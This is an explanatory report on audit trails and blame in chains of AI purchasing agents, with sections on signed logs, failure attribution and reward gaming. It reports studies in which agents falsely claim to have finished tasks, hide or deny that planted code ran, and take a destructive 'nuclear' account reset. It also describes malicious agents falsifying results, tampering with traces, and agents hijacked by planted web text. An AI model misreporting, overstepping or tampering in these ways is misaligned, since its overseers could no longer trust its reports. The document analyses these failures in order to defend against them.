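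Even a random reference lets companies link a person's activities. Luitel would therefore make it short-lived and visible only to those taking part in the task. The companies would still need to keep it in their records after it expires so that it could be used in a dispute two months later.

Luitel reports that a February 2026 draft NIST paper on agent identity starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The glove order passes from one firm to another at nearly every step.

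The longer such a chain is, the more likely it is to have a gap. If each hand-over independently leaves a usable record 95% of the time, the chance of a complete set of records over n hand-overs is 0.95ⁿ. The table shows this chance for 95% and two other rates.

| Usable record at each hand-over | Full chain over 4 hand-overs | Full chain over 8 hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
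| 99% | 96% | 92% |

For a chain of eight hand-overs to be complete 95% of the time, each hand-over would have to leave a usable record about 99.4% of the time.

Keeping a second copy makes a complete audit trail much more likely to survive. If both firms store the same co-signed record and each copy survives 95% of the time, at least one survives 99.75% of the time. A chain of eight hand-overs is then complete 98% of the time. If a record is still lost, a shared task reference lets an investigator connect the records on either side of the gap.

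The rates are invented for the example, and the assumption that records are lost independently is optimistic. One firm may handle three of the hand-overs and lose all its records in the same fault. A dishonest firm can also choose which records to lose, keeping 99% of them and deleting the one an investigator needs.

### Fingerprints without originals

To protect privacy, Sahu recommends putting digests in receipts instead of the text itself, because receipts are kept longer and shared more widely than ordinary logs. As a result, a receipt can easily still exist after what it describes is gone.

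Suppose the purchasing firm deletes saved web pages after 30 days and the clinic complains on day 45. The receipt still contains the digest of the doctored product page, but without a copy of the page to compare with it, the investigator can't tell what the agent read.

Short, predictable texts are an exception. If she suspects that the original was "gloves, at most $N", with N a whole number up to 10,000, a computer can hash every possibility in less than a second and find the match. Anyone else who holds the receipt can do the same, so the digest does little to keep such a text secret. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents such guesses, but the firm must then keep that value too.

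A missing file is easy to notice because its digest remains, but it's harder to tell whether the firm deleted the file under its normal rules or to avoid blame. The remedy is to keep originals for as long as a dispute is likely, preferably encrypted and held by more than one party. This takes more storage and increases the harm from a break-in. Somebody also has to set the retention period. According to Luitel, Google's payment protocol doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later.

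### What signed logs can prove about a machine

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) shows which faults can be traced to a particular computer using signed logs. In this system, each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. The sender includes a signed digest of its log with every message, and the recipient logs the message and returns a signed digest of its own log. Each then has evidence that the other logged the message.

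Other computers, called witnesses, collect the signed digests, request the log from which the digests were computed, and run the logged inputs through a reference copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault, and anyone can check that proof.

In one example, a server with ten units of storage grants eight to one client and five to another. Each client sees a normal reply. The server might try to hide the excess by keeping a separate log for each client, but the witnesses hold signed digests from both. No single chain can contain both digests unless it also contains both grants, so the server either reveals the fault or fails to produce a consistent log.

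PeerReview calls a machine "exposed" if there is proof against it and "suspected" if it just hasn't answered. A supplier that takes an order and never acknowledges it would only be suspected, since its network might be slow, and it could clear itself by answering. PeerReview can do no more than this about the withheld receipt.

Its guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The same inputs always produce the same outputs.
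- Messages between correct machines eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can forge signatures or break the hash function, and each key belongs to one known machine.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of the software.
- For each machine, either the machine itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

Even then, some faults go undetected. A weather station can record a light breeze as a gale, and its log will still be consistent. A machine can also break the rules in a message to an accomplice who doesn't report it.

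AI agents fit the first assumption badly, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. One workaround would be to log the model's output as an input, like the weather station's report, and replay only the ordinary software around it. Witnesses could then prove that the purchasing firm's software placed an order above the $500 limit, but not that the model should have chosen another supplier, or even that the logged output came from the model.

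If PeerReview has to catch every detectable fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of machines, which limits it to systems of some hundreds. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault makes much larger systems practical. PeerReview also depends on witnesses to do the checking, and a purchasing firm may not want to spend money auditing its rivals. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) later addressed accountability among selfish participants.

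Haeberlen and colleagues had to let machines discard old logs, and recommend keeping entries for months. Proof of a fault remains valid after the log is discarded, because anyone can check it without the full log. But suspicion can lapse, so a machine that stays silent long enough may become trusted again.

PeerReview also can't expose behavior that the system's rules allow. If a storage network lets members contribute nothing, PeerReview can't expose those who do so, even if other members find it unfair. The manipulated glove order broke no rule either, so even with every log intact and every witness honest, PeerReview would not have flagged the purchasing agent or prompted an investigation of whoever edited the product page.

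## Tests of false reports and of finding the responsible agent

When an agent finishes a job, it usually sends the user a short account of what it did. If a purchasing agent reports that it compared three suppliers and chose the cheapest, the buyer will probably believe it, and an investigator may well start from that account. Several studies have compared such accounts with independent records. Others have tested whether anyone can identify the agent at fault from a full log.

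### Claims of finished work

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat channels and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February trying to break the agents. The paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong and describes some attacks that failed.

In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a made-up password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails, and after some searching it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. The agent then reported that the reset was complete.

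The agent had actually disabled its own email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere, with agents reporting that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The announcement also left out that someone other than the agent's owner had made the request, which is the fact an investigator would most want to know.

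Another case study concerns people who pose as an agent's owner. Shapira and colleagues warn that a displayed identity is not verified authority. If a stranger in a chat channel took the buyer's name and ordered toner, the agent might honestly report that the buyer had ordered it, because that would match everything the agent saw, but the report would be wrong.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because its researchers were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate rates. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents, against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. An agent with one user and fewer permissions might do better.

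### Hidden code that the final report left out

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, in which they knew exactly what had happened on the machine. The test relies on how the Python programming language finds modules, which are files of ready-made code that programs load. Python may look for a module in the current folder before it looks in the proper library, so someone who plants a file with the right name in that folder can get their own code to run. If the planted file then passes the genuine module on to the program, the program works as usual.

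Each agent received a one-sentence request to process data in a folder that contained such a file. The hidden code was harmless and only wrote a marker file. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files, so the agent could not tamper with that record. The researchers tested 15 models six times each, for 90 trials.

The hidden code ran in 62 of them. The agents' final reports on those trials break down as follows.

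| What the agent reported at the end | Trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the security issue | 49 |
| The issue, without denying that the code had run | 10 |
| The issue, with a false denial that the code had run | 3 |

In the three trials with a denial, the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs of the hidden code.

The agents' failure to report the issue was only partly due to not noticing it. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent at some point wrote something that showed awareness of the risk, such as a note that the file did something odd. Only 13 reports mentioned the issue, so in at least 33 trials the agent noticed something and left it out. These omissions are perhaps more forgivable than they sound, because the user had asked for a data summary and the code did no damage. False denials are harder to excuse, but there were only three, which is too few to judge reliably how common they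 are.

Agents' stated intentions were also unreliable. One agent wrote that it should not run the planted file, then used a library that loaded it. A log of an agent's stated plans is therefore a poor substitute for a log of what the computer did.

The files left behind could wrongly suggest either that the hidden code had not run or that it had. Agents deleted the marker in 6 of the 62 trials and overwrote it in 4. In another trial, the hidden code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report under the marker's name. Only the outside monitor and the log of commands, read together, showed what had happened in each case.

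The 62 out of 90 is not a rate to expect in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues used one agent program, in an isolated machine without internet access, and some agents may have guessed that they were being tested. Results also varied greatly between models. The code never ran with GPT-6 Astra, but with 11 of the 15 models it ran every time the researchers used the harder-to-spot version of the trick.

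### Comparing the report with receipts

Software can catch some of an agent's false reports by checking them against signed records of its tool calls. In Abhinaba Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the model labels each claim in its answer by source: a tool's output, an inference from that output, an outside page, a search that found nothing, or no source. The software then looks up the matching receipt. If the purchasing agent reports three offers and the receipt for its search records two, the software flags the claim.

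Basu tested this on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without, in four languages.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a name or a price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

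Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean answers. The best rival method compared caught 68%, with false alarms on 10%. The 91% is slightly puzzling, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Either figure is good for a check that takes about 12 milliseconds.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where two-thirds of the answers contained an error. If only 50 answers in 1,000 contained one, the software would catch about 45 of them but also flag 38 of the 950 error-free ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. Basu also planted the benchmark's errors using a fixed procedure, and real errors may be subtler.

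Receipts of this kind would probably not have revealed the hidden code. The receipt for a Python command would contain the command and its output, but not the name of a file that Python loaded while running it. Nor would they have revealed the doctored product page in the glove order because, as Basu acknowledges, a receipt is valid even when the tool returns false information.

### Finding the faulty agent in a log

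Even if every log is complete and accurate, someone still has to decide which agent made the mistake when the clinic receives gardening gloves. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Given the log of a failure, an AI model has to name the agent responsible and the step where that agent went wrong.

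The benchmark assigns responsibility for a failed job to the agent that made the earliest "decisive error". The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the job succeed.

For the gardening gloves, the log might read:

1. The assistant asks the purchasing agent for "gloves", leaving out "examination".
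2. The purchasing agent picks gardening gloves without asking what kind the clinic needs.
3. The purchasing agent places the order.

Correcting either step 1 or step 2 would have saved the order. Under the benchmark's rule, the assistant is responsible because step 1 came first. That rule is sensible for engineers who want to know what to repair, but less convincing for deciding who should pay, since the purchasing firm could easily have asked.

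The definition also covers only agents that appear in the log. In the manipulated order, the earliest decisive error would be the purchasing agent's choice of supplier, and the supplier's owner, who planted the text, could not be identified as responsible.

Three experts wrote the answer key by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers before discussing them, so some of the key is a matter of judgement.

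Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having OpenAI's GPT-4o read the logs. These are the average scores across the benchmark's two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Choose the half with the error, then repeat | 40.5% | 13.6% |
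| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The method that read the whole log at once named the right agent most often but did worse than guessing at finding the right step. The best method for finding steps scored barely above chance. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because an agent may act many times and choosing any of its steps identifies the agent. The agent's name leads to an operator, but an operator who disputes the finding will ask what the agent did wrong, and an accuser who chose the wrong step will have no good answer.

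The methods did better on many failures taken together. In the one system with enough cases to compare, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A clinic could perhaps use them to notice that one firm's agents keep failing, though it shouldn't rely on them in a dispute over a single order.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The later tools AgenTracer and GraphTracer use smaller models trained specifically to trace failures, and these outperform much larger general models. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best of four automated judges sorted failures into categories with a kappa of 0.76 against human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but categorizing a failure is a different task from identifying the responsible agent.

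The same work argues that agents are sometimes wrongly blamed. A broken test or a missing permission can make a correct action look like a mistake, so investigators should rule these out first, for example by running the same agent in a different environment to see whether the failure recurs. Sometimes the fault lies in a chain of events, as when outdated information leads to a plausible but wrong plan that another agent carries out faithfully. When the evidence fits several causes equally well, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the verdict "unresolved", an option that Who&When doesn't offer.

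### When an agent is trying to shift the blame

The failures in Who&When were honest mistakes, but a dishonest agent can also make someone else look responsible. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chains where each agent does part of a job and decides which agent should do the rest. Nobody plans the route beforehand or sees all of it.

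They describe five ways for a malicious agent to corrupt the answer or the record of the work:

- **Direct falsification.** It gives the user a wrong answer.
- **Delegated falsification.** It instructs an honest agent to give the user a wrong answer.
- **Intermediate falsification.** It passes a wrong partial result to the next agent.
- **Task rewriting.** It changes the user's request, so that everyone after it solves the wrong problem.
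- **Trace tampering.** It alters, removes or invents entries in the list of work already done.

Direct falsification is the only type in which the culprit has to deliver the false answer itself. In an intermediate falsification, for example, a dishonest price-comparison agent could falsely report that $480 is the lowest price. The honest purchasing agent would then recommend the supplier offering that price and sign the recommendation. An investigator who looked only at the last signature would blame the purchasing firm.

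To counter this, Laws and colleagues put the user's signed task and each agent's signed hand-over into a hash chain. After the job, an auditing program checks the chain. If the chain passes, an AI model reads a summary of what each agent received, did and handed over, and names the malicious agent.

The attacks were tested on teams of four agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent held part of the information needed for the answer. There were 20 tasks with five trials each. Without an attacker, the teams solved 91%. The second column below covers only tasks the team had solved without an attacker and in which the malicious agent took part. "Culprit included" means the malicious agent was among those the auditor blamed.

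| Attack | Answer became wrong | Culprit included | Agents blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Delegated falsification | 86% | 99% | 1 |
| Intermediate falsification | 46% | 83% | 1 |
| Task rewriting | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Trace tampering | 43% | 100% | 2 |

Delegated falsification sometimes failed because the honest agent noticed the trick and gave the correct answer. Intermediate falsification was the hardest to trace, probably because the false result looked like any other contribution. Each agent held facts that the others lacked, so the auditor often had nothing to check a claim against.

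In the last two attacks, the next agent's checks detected the tampering while the job was running. The auditor then blamed both the sender and the receiver. If the receiver complains that a message had a bad signature, the sender may have sent it that way, or the receiver may be lying. Without a trusted witness to the exchange, nobody can tell which. Laws and colleagues suggest counting how often each agent appears in such complaints. An agent that keeps appearing with different partners is probably guilty, but in a single dispute the auditor still blames one innocent agent.

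Across the paper's 13 attacks, some of which waste money or extract private data, the culprit was among the accused 98% of the time. Precision, which gives half credit when two agents are accused and one is the culprit, averaged 83%. The signatures and checks added almost nothing to the running time. When undetected, one attack multiplied the amount of text the agents had to process by 7.7, and another obtained 94% of the relevant past tasks stored in an honest agent's memory.

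The wording of the auditor's instructions greatly affected how often it found the culprit. Laws and colleagues compared their own instructions with a version adapted from Who&When, in which the auditor is asked who made a mistake, with no mention of malice. On seven attacks that needed the AI model's judgement, the auditor found the culprit 96% of the time with their instructions and 64% with the adapted version. When the attacker asked another agent for its stored memories, the auditor identified the attacker only 14% of the time with the adapted version, presumably because asking a question doesn't look like a mistake.

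These results are impressive, but they depend on the auditor being told that exactly one agent is malicious. It is instructed to choose one even if none stands out, so it would accuse an agent even when all were honest. The paper doesn't report a rate of false accusations for such cases. They would arise, because honest teams got 9% of the tasks wrong, and a user who complained about one of those answers would be given the name of an innocent agent. The tests also exclude collusion, so two dishonest agents working together might be much harder to identify.

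Even a correct accusation may not identify the person responsible. Laws et al. count an agent as malicious if someone has hijacked it with planted text. By that definition, accusing the purchasing agent in the manipulated glove order would be correct, and the purchasing firm would take the blame for what the supplier's owner did.

### Checking the work itself

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to check whether a signed claim of finished work is true: direct inspection, a trusted third party, a cryptographic proof, and agreement among several checkers.

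Direct inspection works well when the result is easy to see and judge. The clinic can open the boxes and count the gloves, and a programmer can test code that an agent wrote. The price comparison is harder to inspect because the prices on the supplier's page may have changed by the time anyone checks.

A third party, such as a human expert or an auditing agent, could repeat the comparison for a clinic that lacks the time or skill. The clinic should choose the checker, because one paid by the purchasing firm has a reason to be lenient. If the checker is an AI model, the agent under review might hide instructions in its work to manipulate the checker. The planted text that misled the purchasing agent could also mislead a checker that read the doctored product page.

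A firm with confidential data could use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the input. But according to Basu, such proofs take minutes per query for an AI agent, and they show only that the model ran correctly, not that its answer is true. The manipulated order would pass, because the model did read the doctored page and choose that supplier.

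The last option is to pay several checkers to judge the result and reward those who agree with the majority. The hope is that each will tell the truth, because the truth is what it expects the others to report. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. If all three use the same AI model and read the same page, they may all make the same mistake, and the majority is no better than a single checker. Tomašev and colleagues do warn about reliance on a few underlying models, though they also suggest this kind of voting to make AI checks more robust. It would help to use different models, and to let each checker collect its own evidence.

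Checking everything is expensive, so they also describe a cheaper arrangement, in which the parties assume the work is good unless the client objects within a set period. The agent's side puts down a deposit, and a client who objects must match it. A panel decides the dispute if software can't. This suits faults that the client will notice, but the clinic would not have objected, because it didn't know that the same gloves cost $390 elsewhere.

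### Signed reports on the next agent

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system of signed reports for long chains, in which each firm vouches for the subcontractor it hired. If the purchasing firm hires a third firm's agent to compare prices, for example, it might report that the comparison is complete, with a quality score of 0.87. The software company then has to judge only how well the purchasing firm checks its suppliers, perhaps using a certificate from an outside body.

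If the purchasing firm is careless, its report is nearly worthless but looks the same as a careful firm's. To illustrate the size of the problem with invented rates, suppose that the subcontractor gets 10% of its comparisons wrong, and that a proper check catches 90% of the errors and never rejects good work.

| How the purchasing firm checks | Approved comparisons that are wrong | Chance of finding at least one error in ten random rechecks |
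|---|---|---|
| It checks every comparison | 1.1% | 10% |
| It checks one in five and approves the rest unread | 8.4% | 58% |
| It approves everything unread | 10% | 65% |

Checking one in five is hardly better than not checking at all. The software company could discover this by rechecking some approved work itself. The last column shows the results of rechecking, assuming the company spots every error in the work it rechecks. Ten rechecks are not enough to be sure. A certificate wouldn't be enough either, because it shows that the firm has a checking procedure, not that anyone followed it on this job.

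A dishonest purchasing firm has more options. It could approve poor work in return for a commission. It could invent the subcontractor, create a key for it and sign both sides of the exchange. It could also change the subcontractor's result from $390 to $480, then report that the subcontractor did poor work.

The subcontractor's own signature would expose the altered price if its signed result reached the software company unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues want the purchasing firm to pass on the statements of the agents below it. But the purchasing firm controls what it forwards, so it would be safer for the subcontractor to send the signed result directly to the software company or register a digest of it in a public log. These measures would not detect an invented subcontractor or a bribe, because every signature would be valid. Detecting those requires outside evidence, such as a company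 register or payment records.

The proposal also has a gap. At one point, the software company is supposed to verify the subcontractor's signed statement to confirm that the purchasing firm did its checking. But that statement shows only that the subcontractor stands by its work, not that the purchasing firm ever looked at it.

An AI agent that writes the reports may also leave things out without dishonest intent, as most agents did in the tests with hidden code. Those agents were reporting on their own work, and there is no comparable measurement for reports on another agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but did not test it.

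Signed reports are still useful once someone discovers an error. The purchasing firm can't easily deny that it vouched for the comparison, and the software company can hold the firm responsible for it without finding the subcontractor. This gives an honest firm a reason to check properly, at least where errors are usually discovered.

The reports would be more useful if they included the evidence behind them. Instead of a score of 0.87, the purchasing firm could send the subcontractor's signed list of prices, saved copies of the pages it had checked, and a list of those it had skipped. The software company could then repeat part of the check, and an investigator might find the planted text in one of the saved pages. However, the firm would have to reveal who its supplier is.

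## Spam, duplicate identities and rewards for recorded work

Suppose the software company starts paying purchasing firms $2 for every price comparison that has a valid action receipt. A firm could collect $2,000 a day by having its agent compare the same three glove listings a thousand times, even though nobody needs the repeated comparisons. Every receipt would be genuine because the agent would do the work, and an auditor who repeated the comparisons would find them correct.

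Receipts become worth gaming once they bring in money, a better reputation or access to a service. Signatures and anchors do little to prevent this gaming, because an authentic, complete and true record can still describe worthless work.

### Four ways to build an empty record

| Move | Example | Why the receipts are valid | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding with trivial acts | An agent repeats the same price comparison all day | Each comparison took place | Nobody uses the results |
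| Trading with oneself | A firm's owner sets up a shop and orders from it | Both buyer and seller sign | The money returns to where it started |
| Posing as many users (a Sybil attack) | One person opens 500 accounts that praise the same agent | Each account has its own key | The accounts share funding, timing or wording |
| Choosing only easy tasks | An agent accepts orders for common gloves and declines rare ones | Every recorded order succeeded | Somebody kept a list of the jobs it declined |

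People can combine these moves, like the man who used fake accounts to stream his own music on Spotify. Agents make Sybil attacks especially easy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. That seems realistic for any system that lets people create their own keys.

Choosing easy tasks needn't involve any deceit, but it can make a worse agent look better. Here are invented results for two purchasing agents with 100 orders each:

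| | Common items | Rare items | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 93 of 95 succeeded (98%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 96% |
| Agent B | 40 of 40 (100%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 82% |

Agent B does better on both kinds of order, yet its overall score is 14 points lower. A fair comparison would score common and rare items separately, and someone other than the agent's operator would have to classify them. It would also count declined jobs, but declining a job leaves no action receipt unless the client records the offer. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is among deployed agents. The data on the other three moves is much better.

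### Packages published for tokens

The npm registry is a public collection of JavaScript packages, or ready-made pieces of code, that anyone with an account can publish. At the start of 2024, a project called tea introduced a scheme that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens, based partly on a reputation score.

Some people wrote software to collect the tokens. OSV's *MAL 2025 180290* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, describes how it typically works. Scripts inside a package repeatedly remove the setting that keeps it private, change the version number, generate a random name (often with an Indonesian theme) and publish the result.

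*How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) found 71,710 such packages, or 2% of all public packages on npm. Its method also counts any package that depends, even indirectly, on one already identified as fake. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged packages by hand and found no mistakes, which gave them 95% confidence that at most 3% were wrongly flagged. That check doesn't show how many fakes the method missed. None of the 1,000 most depended-on packages were flagged, which suggests that the spam hadn't reached the top of the rankings.

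Amazon later found over 150,000 malicious packages, compared with the 15,000 that the security firm Sonatype reported in April 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. In between, other reports had identified roughly 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. These counts come from different methods and dates, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but they show that the spam continued long after people knew about it.

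Signed publication records would not have stopped any of this. Each package would have had a valid record of which account published it, and that record would have been part of the claim for a reward.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries in which agents list themselves and clients rate them. The registries run on public blockchains, where anyone can create any number of accounts (wallets). In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, and counted 173,473 registered agents.

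A registry blocks ratings from an agent's owner or authorised operator, but the owner can get around this by using a new wallet. Reviewers don't need to have used the agent. The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

Few fake ratings are necessary. If an agent has n ratings that average m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift the average to a target T is

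k = n(T − m) / (100 − T), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 85 would need two perfect ratings (4 × 5 / 10) to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

The registries don't limit ratings to between 0 and 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to decide which reviewers to count. But it relies on others to build systems for judging reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues write that these don't exist yet.

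To look for Sybil attacks, they traced the wallet that first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a funding source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

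These percentages probably include some innocent people. Two strangers who buy their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange may receive it from the same wallet. The method excludes funding by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary wallet.

Some of the behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score of 100. All but one did nothing further. At the median fee, those 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16.

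It isn't always clear what the fake reviewers wanted. When an agent also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think automated software may have been filling the registries with ratings. There was also little money to gain. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents.

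### Payments to oneself

A payment seems to be better evidence of real work than a rating, because somebody has to spend money. x402 is a protocol that agents use to pay small amounts for data and other online services, usually in a digital currency tied to the US dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

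These payments are cheap to fake. A company called a facilitator submits each one to the blockchain and covers the fee, so someone who pays himself can get all his money back. Public rankings of services by number of payments give him a reason to do it.

High volume, regular timing and identical small amounts are often signs of fraud, but honest agents also produce them. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever left the payer's group of wallets. They traced where payers got their money and where recipients sent it, then sorted the payments as follows.

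| Result | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: the payer paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. In one of the internal groups, a single wallet funded 337 others with $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the original wallet. The net cost was $6,917, or about 2 cents per hundred payments.

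Duplicate identities also made the market look much broader than it was. The 112 busiest paying wallets accounted for just over half of all payments, but when the researchers grouped wallets by operator, three operators were enough to account for over half.

Ling and colleagues stress that the shared funding in the table's middle row doesn't prove that one person controls a group, since a legitimate company may fund wallets for thousands of customers' agents. They claim only that payments within a group shouldn't count as independent trade. The unattributed payments aren't necessarily genuine. Only $187,861 of their value demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue, though private services may have received more.

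When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, volume began its largest sustained fall. That would fit with free payments having encouraged the fakes. But some of the big groups also shut down that month, so we can't tell from the study how much of the fall was due to the fee.

To deter fake ratings, Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a settled x402 payment, but these results weaken the case for that remedy. At present, nobody checks reviewers' claims to have paid. Of the 770 ratings on Base that included such a claim, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without one.

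Verification would stop people from inventing payments, but an owner could still pay his agent a cent from another of his wallets, get a genuine receipt, and then rate the agent. Counting only money that left the reviewer's own group of wallets would work better, although finding those groups takes the kind of analysis that Ling and colleagues did.

### Real people for hire

A system that excludes fake people can still attract real people who are paid to take part. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, which opened in February 2026. On 20 February, they downloaded all 303 tasks, or bounties, then publicly visible.

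At least 99 bounties came from software, 47 through an MCP connection and 52 with an API key, a code that lets a program use the site. A person can use either route, so an AI agent did not necessarily decide to post them. The study may also have missed some automation, because a program can operate an ordinary web browser. One MCP account posted 20 bounties under three names, typically 28 seconds apart.

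The site's own label for the type of poster was nearly useless, because it was "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 posted by software.

Two researchers independently judged which bounties were abusive and agreed on most of them. Several offers would help someone pose as many users:

- A new email account, registered with a phone service, for $12 to $15. One poster wanted up to 100 workers.
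- A follow on social media for $1, with 500 places.
- A sign-up at a cryptocurrency exchange, including its identity check, for $3 to $5.
- A verified account on a financial platform for $150.

The total number of abusive bounties is unclear because the paper lists 35 in its six categories but counts 51 in its test of screening rules. Those rules flagged 52 bounties and made only one mistake. But the two researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same bounties, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

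Even the "completed" label was weak evidence that anyone had been hired, since 35 of the 37 bounties with that label showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but got no reply and no money. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters systematically get free work this way. That is plausible, but one trial is not much evidence of a systematic practice, and some posters may have closed bounties they no longer wanted.

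### When faking pays

Let G be the gain from one successful fake, P the penalty for being caught, and q the chance of being caught. If making the fake costs nothing, faking pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × P.

If faking gains $2 and has a 4% chance of being caught, the expected gain is 0.96 × $2 = $1.92. The penalty must exceed $1.92 / 0.04 = $48 to make faking unprofitable.

The $48 is what a cheat expects to earn before being caught, and the penalty has to take all of it away. With a 4% chance of being caught on each fake, a cheat gets away with 24 on average, and 24 × $2 = $48.

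This is difficult when identities are cheap. Suppose the software company announces a $500 fine, but a cheat can abandon the identity and lose only a $5 deposit. The real penalty is then $5, and faking pays unless q exceeds 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%. If q is 4%, the cheat would make about $43 on average from each identity, after subtracting the lost deposit, and could then open another.

The calculation assumes that cheaters care only about money and know their chance of being caught. Neither assumption is quite true, but the calculation is still useful for comparing remedies.

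### Deposits, limits and random checks

A $48 deposit would make faking unprofitable in this example. It would also exclude honest people who can't spare $48 for the chance to earn $2 at a time, while a large firm would hardly notice it. The software company could instead hold back each worker's latest $48 of earnings. Workers would then need no money up front, but the deterrent would be weaker, because a cheat who is caught early loses none of his own money. If new identities were free, he could still expect to make about $18 from each one. Holding back earnings would also be hard on anyone who needs to be paid promptly.

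Rate limits cap the rewards one identity can collect, but each fake can still be profitable. If each account may earn ten rewards a day, someone with 100 accounts can earn 1,000. Limits are more useful when new accounts are scarce or expensive. At ten packages a day per account, publishing 80,000 packages from 18 accounts would have taken well over a year, so the spammers would have needed many more accounts. Limits most affect honest heavy users, such as a purchasing firm with thousands of real orders.

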